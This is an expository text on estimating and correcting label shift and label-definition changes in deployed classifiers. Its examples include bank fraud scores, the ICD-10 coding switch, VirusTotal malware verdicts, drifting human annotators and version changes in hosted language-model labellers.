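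This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general way to fit a model when some of the data is missing, here the labels. Each round makes the observed cases at least as probable under the estimated base rate as before. Saerens and his co-authors warned that the process could stop at an estimate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that later researchers ruled this out by showing that the quantity being maximized is concave, so an estimate that is better than its neighbours is also the best overall.

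Saerens and colleagues compared their method with the confusion-matrix method on Ringnorm, the artificial data described in the previous section. The table shows averages over ten runs for five of the nine class mixes they tried.

| True share of the first class | Iterative estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after iterative correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
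| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

The iterative method never needed more than five rounds. Both methods gave estimates too close to the training share of 50%, but the iterative estimates were closer to the true share. The difference barely affected accuracy. At a true share of 10%, correction with the confusion-matrix estimate gave 93.1% accuracy, half a percentage point less than with the iterative estimate.

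The comparison was probably unfair to the confusion-matrix method. Saerens and his co-authors measured the network's error rates on its training cases, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new cases. If the network classified 90% of new cases correctly in each class, it would have assigned 18% of cases to the first class when 10% belonged there. The confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1%, so the method would have hardly corrected the raw count. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring errors on labelled cases held out from training.

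The iterative method still worked with fairly poor scores. When the true share was 20% and the test set had 1,000 cases, cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 raised its estimate from 22.0% to 24.9%, and the confusion-matrix estimate from 24.7% to 28.5%. Shrinking the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference to either estimate.

Saerens and colleagues also used three real medical data sets, with training sets split equally between two classes and test sets in which one class made up 20%. On the diabetes data, the iterative method estimated that share at 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. The gain was almost as large for liver disorders but less than one point for breast cancer, where the network was already right 91.3% of the time. The researchers created the change in class shares themselves by leaving out cases from the smaller class, so label shift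 was built into the test.

Correcting when the base rate hasn't changed makes the results slightly worse, as the row for 50% shows. Saerens et al. and Lipton et al. therefore both recommend testing for a shift before correcting.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The iterative method treats each score as a probability. Suppose the bank's classifier is overconfident and gives flagged applications a score of 60%, although only 42% of them were fraudulent at the old base rate. The method then settles at 23.3% when the true rate is 20%. If the true rate is still 5% and the classifier still flags 8.25% of applications, the method settles at 8.7%, which looks like a large rise in fraud. More data would not help, because the error comes from the scores. The confusion-matrix method gives the right answer in both cases, since it uses only past error rates and the number of flags.

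This matters because neural networks are often overconfident. In experiments cited by Garg and colleagues, the iterative method did worse than BBSE on a network's raw scores and much better once the researchers had recalibrated them with bias-corrected temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one number, fitted on labelled cases, to make all of a model's scores more or less extreme. The bias-corrected version adds an adjustment for each label, which helps when a model overestimates some labels and underestimates others.

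Garg and colleagues showed that the two methods are versions of the same procedure. Both reduce each case to a summary, then find the class shares that would produce the summaries observed among the new cases. BBSE uses the predicted label as its summary, and the iterative method uses the full set of scores. Replacing each application's score with the old fraud rate in its group, 42% or 1.6%, is a coarse form of calibration, which is why the worked example reached the same 20% as the confusion matrix.

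To find out why the iterative method usually does better, they ran it on scores coarsened in this way. Its errors were about the same as BBSE's on artificial data and two sets of images. With finely calibrated scores, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, not from how the method fits the shares.

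Garg and his co-authors also proved that the iterative estimate converges to the truth if the scores are calibrated and their confusion matrix is invertible. They split its error into a sampling part, which shrinks as new cases accumulate, and a miscalibration part, which does not. With more than two labels, the proof requires that, among cases with the same full list of scores, every label occurs as often as its score indicates. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that this strict form of calibration is hard to guarantee, so the method that does best in experiments depends on a condition that operators can rarely verify.

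*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a method that depends less on the exact scores because it counts only each case's most likely label. It first counts the predicted labels of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects each one's scores using the count so far, and adds its most likely label to the count. A final pass corrects all the cases.

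The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under large simulated shifts. Each figure is the mean squared error of the estimated weights, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled cases used for calibration.

| | Raw scores | After bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion-matrix method (regularized) | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Iterative method | 14.1 | 3.2 |
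| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 |

An operator with uncalibrated scores should therefore still prefer the confusion matrix. LEIP's advantage also depends on the type of calibration. On images of handwritten digits with ordinary temperature scaling, LEIP did slightly worse than the iterative method in all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tried.

### Base rates that keep moving

The methods so far estimate a single base rate from one batch of cases, so if the rate keeps changing, the operator has to decide how far back the batch should go. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and the share of fraud rises by one percentage point each week. An estimate from the latest week alone has a standard error of about 1.9 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. Pooling ten weeks reduces this to 0.6 points, but the estimate is then 4.5 points too low, because the average application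 in the pool is four and a half weeks old. Pooling two or three weeks is about the best compromise here, but the bank would have to know how fast the rate is changing to choose it.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, developed a method that does not require knowing in advance how fast the label shares change. In each round, it applies BBSE to a small batch of unlabelled cases to estimate each label's current share. It then measures the model's average loss for each label on old labelled data and weights these losses by the estimated shares to estimate the current overall loss. This works because, under label shift, a given model's average loss within each class stays the same. Several copies of the model learn from these estimates at different learning rates, and the method gives more influence to the copies that do well.

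They measured success by dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with somebody who knew every round's base rates and always used the best model for them. Earlier work had compared against the best single model for the whole period, which is a weak standard when conditions keep changing. Over T rounds, the dynamic regret grows no faster than

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where V is the total movement in the class shares. A rise in fraud from 5% to 20% adds 0.30 to V, 0.15 for each label, whether it happens in a day or over a year. Dividing by T shows that the bound on the average extra loss per round is proportional to the cube root of the average movement per round. Halving the movement lowers the bound by only about a fifth. No method can improve on this rate in general, but Bai and colleagues obtain a better one when the changes follow a pattern, such as the seasons, that makes past data useful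 again.

Newer work adapts the iterative method to streaming data. Hu (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, presents a Bayesian version for single batches and another that updates as cases arrive. On two large image collections, the distance between estimated and true class shares (KL divergence) was up to 40% lower with the batch version than with earlier methods, and up to 12% lower with the online version. Most methods still need a batch, according to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), and Zhang and colleagues name streaming data as a priority for future research.

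### Prediction sets that stay valid

An operator can also use the model to produce a set of labels for each case instead of a single score. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It uses labelled cases held out from training to set how unlikely a label must be, according to the model, before the set can exclude it. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones, so label shift can break it. If the bank's sets contain the true label for 92% of honest applications and 52% of fraudulent ones, they contain it for 90% of all applications when the base rate of fraud is 5%, but only 84% when it is 20%.

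One of the two remedies Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to reweight the held-out cases, so that each fraudulent application counts four times and each honest one 0.84 times. If the weights are exactly right, the 90% guarantee holds again. If they are estimated by BBSE, it holds only in the limit of large samples. In their test on wine-quality data, the estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones.

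The other remedy sets a separate cut-off for each label, so that the sets cover 90% of frauds and 90% of honest applications. Coverage is therefore 90% for any mixture of the two, so the bank doesn't have to estimate the base rate. The guarantee is exact even in small samples. But the sets tend to be larger, and each label needs enough held-out cases of its own. Larger sets are a serious drawback when there are only two labels, because a set containing both "fraudulent" and "honest" gives staff no information. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider calibrated probabilities the better choice for such problems.

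### When the correction goes wrong

Every estimate of the base rate described here assumes that cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose the true fraud rate is again 20%, but the bank now also counts a milder kind of fraud, such as applicants who give their real name and invent an employer. The classifier rarely flags them, so its sensitivity across all frauds falls from 70% to 50%. It then flags 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14% of applications, and the formula with the old sensitivity gives

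(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 13.8%

More data would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. If the classifier flags the milder frauds no more often than it flags honest applications, 13.8% is exactly the share of the older kind of fraud, and the estimate leaves out the milder frauds entirely. The error also makes the adjusted scores too low. A score of 30% becomes 57% instead of the 67% that the true base rate would give. Even 67% would be unreliable for any particular application, because the odds formula also assumes that fraud looks the same as before.

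A change among honest customers can also make the estimated base rate too high. Suppose the bank opens in a new country, where honest applications look unusual to the classifier, and specificity falls from 95% to 90%. With fraud still at 5%, the classifier flags 13% of applications and the formula gives a base rate of 12.3%. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old inputs by the estimated weights and checking whether they match the new inputs. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but the inputs can match even when the label shift assumption is wrong.

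Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested BBSE on a change of this kind. They used 15 pretrained image models to sort white blood cells into five types. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on images from one source and applied it to three other collections, made with different scanners and preparation methods. They resampled each of these collections to six mixes of cell types, giving 18 scenarios. One mix resembled normal adult blood, with 62% neutrophils (the most common type) and 1% basophils.

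Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the cell types, so rare types count as much as common ones. F1 combines a type's sensitivity with its precision, the share of cells assigned to the type that belong to it. BBSE lowered macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average and 0.051 at worst.

Sharma and Tapadiva infer that more than the class shares had changed. BBSE corrects the shares, but the new scanners had also changed the cells' appearance and therefore the classifiers' error rates, which made the estimated shares unreliable. On one collection, for example, a classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes, another cell type, as neutrophils. In the mix resembling normal blood, where 30% of cells are lymphocytes, that error alone would add 17 percentage points to the apparent share of neutrophils. A correction based on this inflated share would then cause the classifier to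 label even more of the doubtful cells as neutrophils.

Their second reason, which has less to do with scanners, is that moving predictions towards the most common type lowers the F1 of rare ones. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in experiments designed so that label shift held. Under extreme shifts, correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average sensitivity across classes. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. Some of the loss in the blood-cell test may therefore reflect the choice of measure, but how much is unclear because every scenario involved a new scanner.

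Sharma and Tapadiva also tried recentring and rescaling the image features for each new collection, giving every predicted cell type equal weight so that the common types did not dominate. This raised average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.059 overall. Adding BBSE brought no further gain, which supports their view that the changed appearance of the cells was the main problem.

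## When the meaning or recording of a label changes

Base-rate correction fails if the definition of fraud has changed since training. A new definition makes the model wrong about only some cases, so operators first need to know which ones.

### The disagreement set

The disagreement set consists of the cases that the old and new definitions label differently. Suppose the bank labels a new account "suspicious" if more than 5,000 euros leave it in its first month, to catch accounts that thieves use to move stolen money. Staff don't want to wait a month, so a model estimates on the first day how likely each account is to exceed the limit. The bank then lowers the limit to 3,000 euros.

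In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) uses the same two thresholds to illustrate that such a revision changes labels only for cases between them, as with the lowered diagnostic limit described earlier. Here, only accounts that send out more than 3,000 and at most 5,000 euros get a new label.

If the model's scores were right for every kind of account under the old rule, they are now too low by

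shortfall(x) = P(3,000 < total ≤ 5,000 | x)

This is the chance that an account with inputs x belongs to the disagreement set. The old score is still right where this chance is zero. The table shows three hypothetical kinds of account, with 1,000 of each.

| | Model's score | Chance of a total between 3,000 and 5,000 | Correct score under the new rule | Score after base-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
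| Students | 10% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| Small traders | 10% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| Importers | 60% | 5% | 65% | 75% |

The base rate rises from 27% to 42%, which doubles the prior odds. The label shift formula would therefore double the odds of every account, which gives the last column. The result is too high for students and importers and far too low for small traders.

No other rescaling would work either. Students and small traders both have a score of 10%, so any formula that uses only the score gives both groups the same new value. The best single value is 31%, the share of suspicious accounts in the two groups together. The bank's scores would then be calibrated again, but they would be 19 points too high for students and 19 points too low for small traders. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank accounts, also falls from 0.78 to 0.65, whereas label shift would have left it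 unchanged.

Definitions can also change in both directions at once. Lamaakal describes a policy that counts a payment as suspicious if it exceeds 5,000 or is foreign, and a revision that combines a lower threshold with a check for an unfamiliar device. A payment of 4,000 from an unfamiliar device becomes suspicious, while a foreign payment of 1,000 from the customer's own phone stops being suspicious. In general,

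P_new(y = 1|x) − P_old(y = 1|x) = P(case gains the label|x) − P(case loses the label|x)

If gains and losses balance overall, the base rate stays the same even though many labels have changed.

The length of a revision is a poor guide to how many cases it affects. Replacing "or" with "and" between two conditions changes one word in the rule, but it changes the label of every case that meets exactly one of the conditions.

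### The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015, American doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases, to record diagnoses. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes have an exact counterpart among the new ones. Insurers and researchers usually use groupers, which collect codes into broader categories such as "heart attack".

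Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 to compare three systems that group diagnosis codes into categories. The claims covered at least 18 million people under 65 in every month. In two of the systems, the prevalence of about one category in six rose or fell by 20% or more at the switch to ICD-10 codes. The age and sex of the insured people hardly changed, and none of the 19 very broad categories in the third system changed by as much. The jumps therefore reflect changes in recording and grouping much more than changes in health.

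The table shows five categories from the grouper that the US government uses to divide money among competing health plans. The last column follows from the other two.

| | People per 10,000 in September 2015 | Jump at the switch | Change per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | +1.2 |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −31.6% | −0.9 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.5 | +92.4% | +25.4 |
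| Diabetes without complications | 116.8 | −19.1% | −22.3 |
| Congestive heart failure | 11.8 | +4.1% | +0.5 |

Heart attacks rose by about as much as unstable angina fell, and the changes in the two diabetes categories nearly cancel out too, as expected if the switch mainly moved patients from one category to another.

For diabetes, the new edition has single codes for combinations such as diabetes with hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). Doctors had previously recorded the two conditions separately, and the grouper did not necessarily treat hypoglycaemia as a complication of diabetes. Heart attacks rose because in 2015 the grouper's maintainers started to include non-STEMI, a type of heart attack that lacks a characteristic sign on the electrocardiogram. The other detailed grouper had already included it, and Ellis and colleagues found no meaningful change in that grouper's heart attack category.

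For a model trained on the first grouper's old heart attack label, the disagreement set consists of patients with non-STEMI. An operator who doubled everyone's predicted risk to match the new total would overstate the risk for patients prone to STEMI. A single adjustment in October 2015 would also have gone out of date for some labels. Over the next 26 months, recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose above its earlier trend by a further 24% of its September 2015 level.

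### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

Clinical models often use diagnosis codes as inputs, outcomes or both. Only a change in the outcome codes is label drift, but changes in the input and outcome codes can both make a model worse at the same time.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a neural network to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. They trained it only on patients from before 2014 and calculated its AUROC for each later month. The AUROC declined gradually at first, then dropped rapidly between October and December 2015. This drop occurred even though the researchers had already used the official tables to convert all the old codes to new ones.

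Both the inputs and the outcomes in this experiment came from codes, so the drop alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it. For heart failure, figures from Ellis and colleagues, drawn from the same commercial insurance database, suggest that it was the inputs, because the number of people with a heart failure diagnosis barely changed at the switch. However, that number could have stayed stable even if different patients received the diagnosis.

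A change in the input codes can harm a model even when its label keeps the same meaning. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used death, which a new coding manual cannot redefine, as the label for 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The share of patients who died stayed stable. The researchers trained separate models on each year's admissions and tested every model on every year. The models generally did better on years with the same edition of codes as their training data than on years with the other edition, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters common to both.

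The timing in this study is approximate because the database, to protect patients, gives admission dates only within three-year periods. The researchers' estimates of the admission year may be a year too early or too late. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the break look sharper than it was, but their main conclusions were the same when they used the original three-year periods.

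A study of two German hospitals raises the opposite possibility, that the outcome codes drifted. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. The AUROC was stable for all three conditions, but the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium shifted at one hospital, and the sepsis curve shifted slightly at the other. The curves for kidney injury stayed stable at both.

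The sepsis and delirium labels came from codes that staff assigned at discharge, while the kidney injury labels came from standard criteria based on laboratory values. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the result, since coding policies change more readily than laboratory criteria, but they did not test this. They did check whether the smaller number of sepsis and delirium cases could be responsible, by shrinking the kidney data and lowering the share of patients with kidney injury. Neither step produced a calibration shift. The cause remains uncertain because sepsis, delirium and kidney injury differ in much more than their labels.

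Records from one of the hospitals do contain signs of a labelling change in earlier years. Recorded delirium became more common there while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise and treat it better. The researchers left out its data from before 2017 because they suspected that many earlier cases had gone unrecorded.

### Malware labels that change every day

Few security researchers can analyse every suspicious file by hand, so many get their labels from VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with about 70 antivirus engines and returns a verdict from each. These verdicts change while the file and the intended meaning of "malicious" stay the same, so this is a labelling change.

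Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, measured how often antivirus engines change their verdicts on the same file. They had 14,423 Windows program files that were new to VirusTotal rescanned every day for more than a year, and collected the verdicts of 65 engines. The verdicts changed about 2.5 million times, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Engine updates were the main cause, but about 15% of the changes happened between two scans by the same version of the same engine.

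Waiting for the verdicts to settle did not help much. Fewer than one file in ten kept all the same verdicts from day 50 to the end of the study. Even after Zhu and colleagues removed the one-day reversals, most files had at least one later change.

Researchers usually combine the verdicts with a threshold, such as calling a file malicious if at least five engines flag it. With a threshold between 2 and 39 engines, the combined label was much more stable than the individual verdicts. At a threshold of 1, a single engine's temporary error could change the label. Yet 50 of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used a threshold of 1, and 104 relied on verdicts from a single day.

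A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues also tested files that they had checked themselves to see whether they were malicious. For ordinary files, thresholds below 15 gave a good balance between missed malware and false alarms. The researchers had difficulty finding any good threshold for harmless programs with deliberately disguised code, a technique some companies use to protect their software from copying.

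A label set by a fixed threshold also depends on which engines VirusTotal uses. Suppose the threshold is 10 flags, and 12 of 60 engines flag an app. If VirusTotal drops 15 engines, including three that flagged the app, only nine flags remain. The app's label changes to "harmless" although every remaining engine gives the same verdict as before.

*Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) describes an Android app that a published collection included as harmless because no engine had flagged it in 2013. When the researchers requested a new scan in 2018, 17 engines flagged it as malicious. Six months later, about ten did. VirusTotal does not routinely rescan old files, so a researcher who downloads a stored report may receive verdicts that are several years old. Salem and colleagues recommend working out a new labelling method from recent reports each time and using it to relabel existing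 collections.

Later labels are usually more accurate because antivirus companies have had time to study the files. But these labels can make a detector look better than it would have been in use. A company that trained a detector in March 2014 could use only the labels available then. If researchers simulate this years later with corrected labels, they train the detector on information that nobody had at the time.

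Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Back to the Future*, measured the effect on 1.1 million program files collected over more than two and a half years. Earlier researchers had required the training files to be older than the test files. When Miller and his co-authors required the training labels to be older too, the share of malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.5% fell from 91% to 72%, so the detector missed about three times as much.

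In the same experiment, detection rose to 77% when a simulated expert labelled 10 well-chosen files a day, and to 89% with 80 files a day. Miller and colleagues found that detection still improved when the expert made occasional labelling errors. A fair test of a detector therefore requires a record of each label and when it arrived, so that the detector can be trained on the labels that existed at the time and its predictions judged against the latest ones.

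### Human annotators

Human judgement can drift within a single labelling project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, that three native speakers labelled for sentiment in eight batches. Overall agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But kappa fell by more than 0.32 across batches. Most of the confusion was between negative and neutral tweets, and two annotators gave long runs of the same label, as if they were labelling without paying attention.

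The time between two people's judgements predicted their agreement better than anything else in the study. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that two annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. With three possible labels, that means they agreed on about 99% and 77% of tweets. Shifting standards could explain the difference, but so could annotators comparing answers when they worked at the same time. If they did compare answers, the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well they would have agreed independently.

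Lower agreement among annotators biases a model in a particular direction only when their errors mostly go one way, for example when tired reviewers accept the default answer "legitimate". If one annotator becomes stricter and another more lenient, the label's overall frequency may stay the same.

Simple attention checks can miss this. In the picture-naming data described earlier, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* selects three workers whose accuracy changed markedly during the session. Two of them passed the ten checks mixed in with the pictures, because their accuracy declined gradually and they were still paying attention.

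### Hosted language models as labellers

Organisations now often use language models to assign labels that people used to assign, such as whether a complaint describes fraud. A provider that hosts the model can change or withdraw it, and the customer may then get different labels for the same text without having changed anything.

Facchini (2026) documents such a change in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch identical and varying the founder's name and university. One OpenAI model received the same prompts, under the same dated identifier, in September 2025 and September 2026. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about four fifths as large in the second year, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different.

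The cause is unknown. The first round of data did not include the name of the model that answered, so the comparison relies on the program that sent the requests to identify it. The decisions were about investments, but a provider's changes would affect a labelling task in the same way. Facchini tested three other models in 2025. By 2026, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn the third from the service used for the first test.

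An abrupt change is easier to trace. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly tested OpenAI models over 18 months on predicting an electronic property of materials. The size of one model's errors changed sharply within a day in November 2024, when the provider changed the service behind it.

Replacing a model openly is safer only if someone checks what the new version does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions from three model families scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, although teams often plan for a newer model to judge more harshly. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially written test items, but much less clearly so on the proposals.

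In the third family, Mistral-Small, the average score also became more lenient. A larger problem was that the scores were so coarse that 93% had the same value, and when the researchers picked the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed. If a new version only adds half a point to every score, subtracting half a point restores the old standard. If the order of the proposals changes as well, no adjustment of the scores can restore it.

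A newer version is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive models on four sets of judgements. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size brought a reliable improvement. No MiniMax release was a reliable improvement on the one before it.

Some disagreement between versions is ordinary noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a test in which one fixed version of Google's Gemini compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, on the setting meant to minimise randomness. The verdicts flipped in 6.4% of cases on average. All the flips came from ten of the 50 pairs, and the overall winner was the same every time. If a new version changes 6% of the labels, an operator cannot conclude that its standard is different without first measuring how often the old version's labels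 change when it is rerun on the same items.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes a routine for projects that use such labels. Researchers record the exact model version, keep a fixed set of test items and rerun it whenever the version changes. If kappa changes by more than, say, 0.05, they stop to find the cause or have the new version relabel the entire dataset. This avoids mixing two standards in the same training data. *Who Drifted* mixes test items into the ordinary work at regular intervals, since a provider may not announce a change.

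An organisation can keep using its old labeller only if that labeller remains available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of eight hosted models disappeared about a month after the measurements, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. An organisation that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep using the same version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends such models for this reason, but adds that the developer can still update or withdraw the weights. Researchers therefore need to save their own copy.

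### Relabelling, discarding and training on recent data

When the bank lowers its limit to 3,000 euros, the most thorough repair is to apply the new rule to all past accounts and retrain the model. The bank can do this because it still has each account's total. If it had stored only the label "suspicious" or "not suspicious", it could not tell a total of 4,000 euros from one of 400.

Missing detail is a serious problem with the old medical records. The new combined code for diabetes with hypoglycaemia requires the doctor to have judged one a complication of the other, but a record that lists the two separately does not show whether the doctor did. Code conversion tables cannot supply that missing judgement.

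The simplest alternative is to discard everything from before the change. The remaining data have consistent labels, but there are few historical examples to train on at first. In one of Lee and colleagues' heart failure experiments, the first three months under ICD-10 supplied 1,706 patients for training, compared with 26,408 from before the switch. The bank would also have to wait a month for each new account's label. Discarding old data makes most sense when the old labels are unreliable and nobody can correct them, as with the early delirium records.

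Lee and colleagues tried to keep using the old data by giving more weight to patients whose codes resembled those recorded after the switch. They also trained the models to represent old and new patients in similar ways. This only slightly improved the predictions of the four kinds of neural network for which full results are given here. In the hardest heart failure task, predicting a year ahead, their accuracy stayed between 53% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Reweighting can help when the mix of inputs has changed, but it doesn't correct the old labels. If the bank gave more weight to old accounts with totals of 4,000 euros, the wrong labels on those accounts would only influence the model more.

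Training on a sliding window of recent cases is a compromise between using all the data and starting again. Until the window moves past the change, it contains labels made under both definitions, so similar accounts have contradictory labels. A shorter window drops the old labels sooner but leaves fewer examples of rare cases. Operators who know the date of the change can do better by relabelling or removing the affected cases immediately.

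### Repairing only what the new rule affects

Lamaakal's 2026 method aims to get nearly the same result as complete relabelling while examining far fewer records. It requires the old and new rules in a form that a computer can run, and a record of how each past case received its label. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program compares the rules and lists the conditions that differ.
2. It looks for cases whose labels cannot have changed and sets them aside.
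3. It applies the new rule to the remaining cases. If the rule needs a human judgement, people label a selection of them.
4. It updates the existing model with the corrected cases, along with a sample of unchanged ones so that the model does not get worse at those.

As an example of the second step, suppose a payment counts as suspicious if it exceeds the limit "and" goes to a new recipient. When the limit falls, a payment to a familiar recipient still isn't suspicious because it fails the second condition, so the program can set it aside without checking the amount. If the rule used "or" instead, the program could set aside every payment to a new recipient, since those are suspicious at any limit. Lamaakal proves that this reasoning works for any combination of "and", "or" and "not", provided the records of past labels are complete.

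Lamaakal tested the method on RuleShift-Bench, a collection of four datasets with artificial changes in definition. The datasets contain 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, 299,285 census records, 2.5 million records of network traffic and 169,343 scientific papers. The changes include new thresholds, added or removed conditions, and swaps between "and" and "or". The table gives averages over the four datasets and five types of change.

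| | Accuracy | Changed cases found | Past cases reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |
| Train on the most recent 20% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 389 s |
| Retrain after a drift alarm | 87.6% | 66.0% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |

The disagreement set contained 10.8% of past cases on average. Keeping the old model reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, close to that share. Lamaakal's method recovered almost all of the loss in less than a fifth of the time of complete retraining. Reprocessing only the selected cases cut the time from 993 seconds to 515, and updating the model instead of rebuilding it cut that to 179.

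The proof guarantees that the program never sets aside a case whose label has changed, but in the benchmark the method missed 5.4% of such cases. It missed only 1.6% without the step that certifies cases as unchanged, so that step seems to have wrongly set aside some cases whose labels had changed. Presumably the records did not meet the conditions of the proof.

Lamaakal's method stores each version of the rule with its model, so a bank that goes back to the 5,000 limit can start from the old model. The method's accuracy was 91.5% when a rule first applied and 90.6% when the rule returned after two others. Complete retraining reached 91.4% the first time but only 84.8% when the rule returned. This drop is puzzling, because retraining on the same data with the same rule should give about the same model, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of storing versions. Storing them is still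 worthwhile, because without the old rule nobody can work out which cases a revision affected.

The time saved may not matter much in simple cases. Complete relabelling and retraining took under 17 minutes on average, and even the 6.4 million payments took half an hour. A bank that changes one threshold a year can wait that long, and complete relabelling has fewer steps that can go wrong. The selective method is more useful when applying the rule takes a lot of work, for example because it needs information from many databases or an expert's time. It helps less when a revision affects most cases.

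Above all, the method needs an explicit rule. It suits a limit of 3,000 euros much better than a decision to count swindles as fraud, which requires someone to read the cardholder's account. Human reviewers label such cases. With 32 human labels, choosing uncertain cases from the affected region gave a macro-F1 of 89.2%, compared with 85.8% when choosing them from the whole dataset. When annotators become tired or a provider replaces a language model, there may be no revised rule to compare, so operators have to relabel a sample to find the affected cases.

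### Who decides which definition is correct

Data can show which cases get different labels under two definitions, but not which definition to use. Testing the old model does not show this either, because it was trained with the 5,000 limit and will score better on labels that use the same limit.

The two detailed medical groupers produced different counts of people who had heart attacks before October 2015 because they categorized non-STEMI differently. The correct label for a patient record can depend on the model's purpose. For a model that predicts payments to health plans, the right label is the one in the payment rules, even if cardiologists would define the category differently. For a model that helps doctors choose a treatment, the payment category is relevant only if it matches a medical distinction.

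Malware researchers have no comparable authority. The Android app that 17 engines flagged in 2018 was adware, software that shows unwanted advertisements. Several well-known engines, including those of Kaspersky and Microsoft, still treated it as harmless in 2019. They may have failed to recognise it, or their makers may not count such adware as malicious. Using more engines would help if some failed to recognise the app, but if their makers define malware differently, a vote among the engines hides that disagreement. The researcher has to decide whether adware counts as malicious before choosing a threshold.

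When the provider of a hosted language model updates it to make it faster or more capable, the update can unintentionally change which cases the model labels as swindles for a customer. The customer remains responsible for decisions based on those labels. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and that they gave less notice than promised in both cases the study could check. A customer that has its own written definition and a set of examples labelled by its own staff can at least reject the new version's labels instead of adopting the provider's definition by default.

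Whoever changes a definition must also decide from what date the new one applies. If the bank retrains its model, last year's account with a total of 4,000 euros should count as suspicious, because the model will predict under the new rule. But an auditor checking whether staff followed the rules last year should treat the same account as not suspicious. The bank therefore needs to keep both labels and record which version of the rule produced each.

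## Why the bias can go unnoticed

A bank knows when it rewrites its definition of fraud, but it gets no notice when criminals change their methods, when different customers start to apply or when its reviewers gradually become stricter. Until labels arrive, the bank can check only the inputs and the scores, and these can look normal even when the scores are badly wrong.

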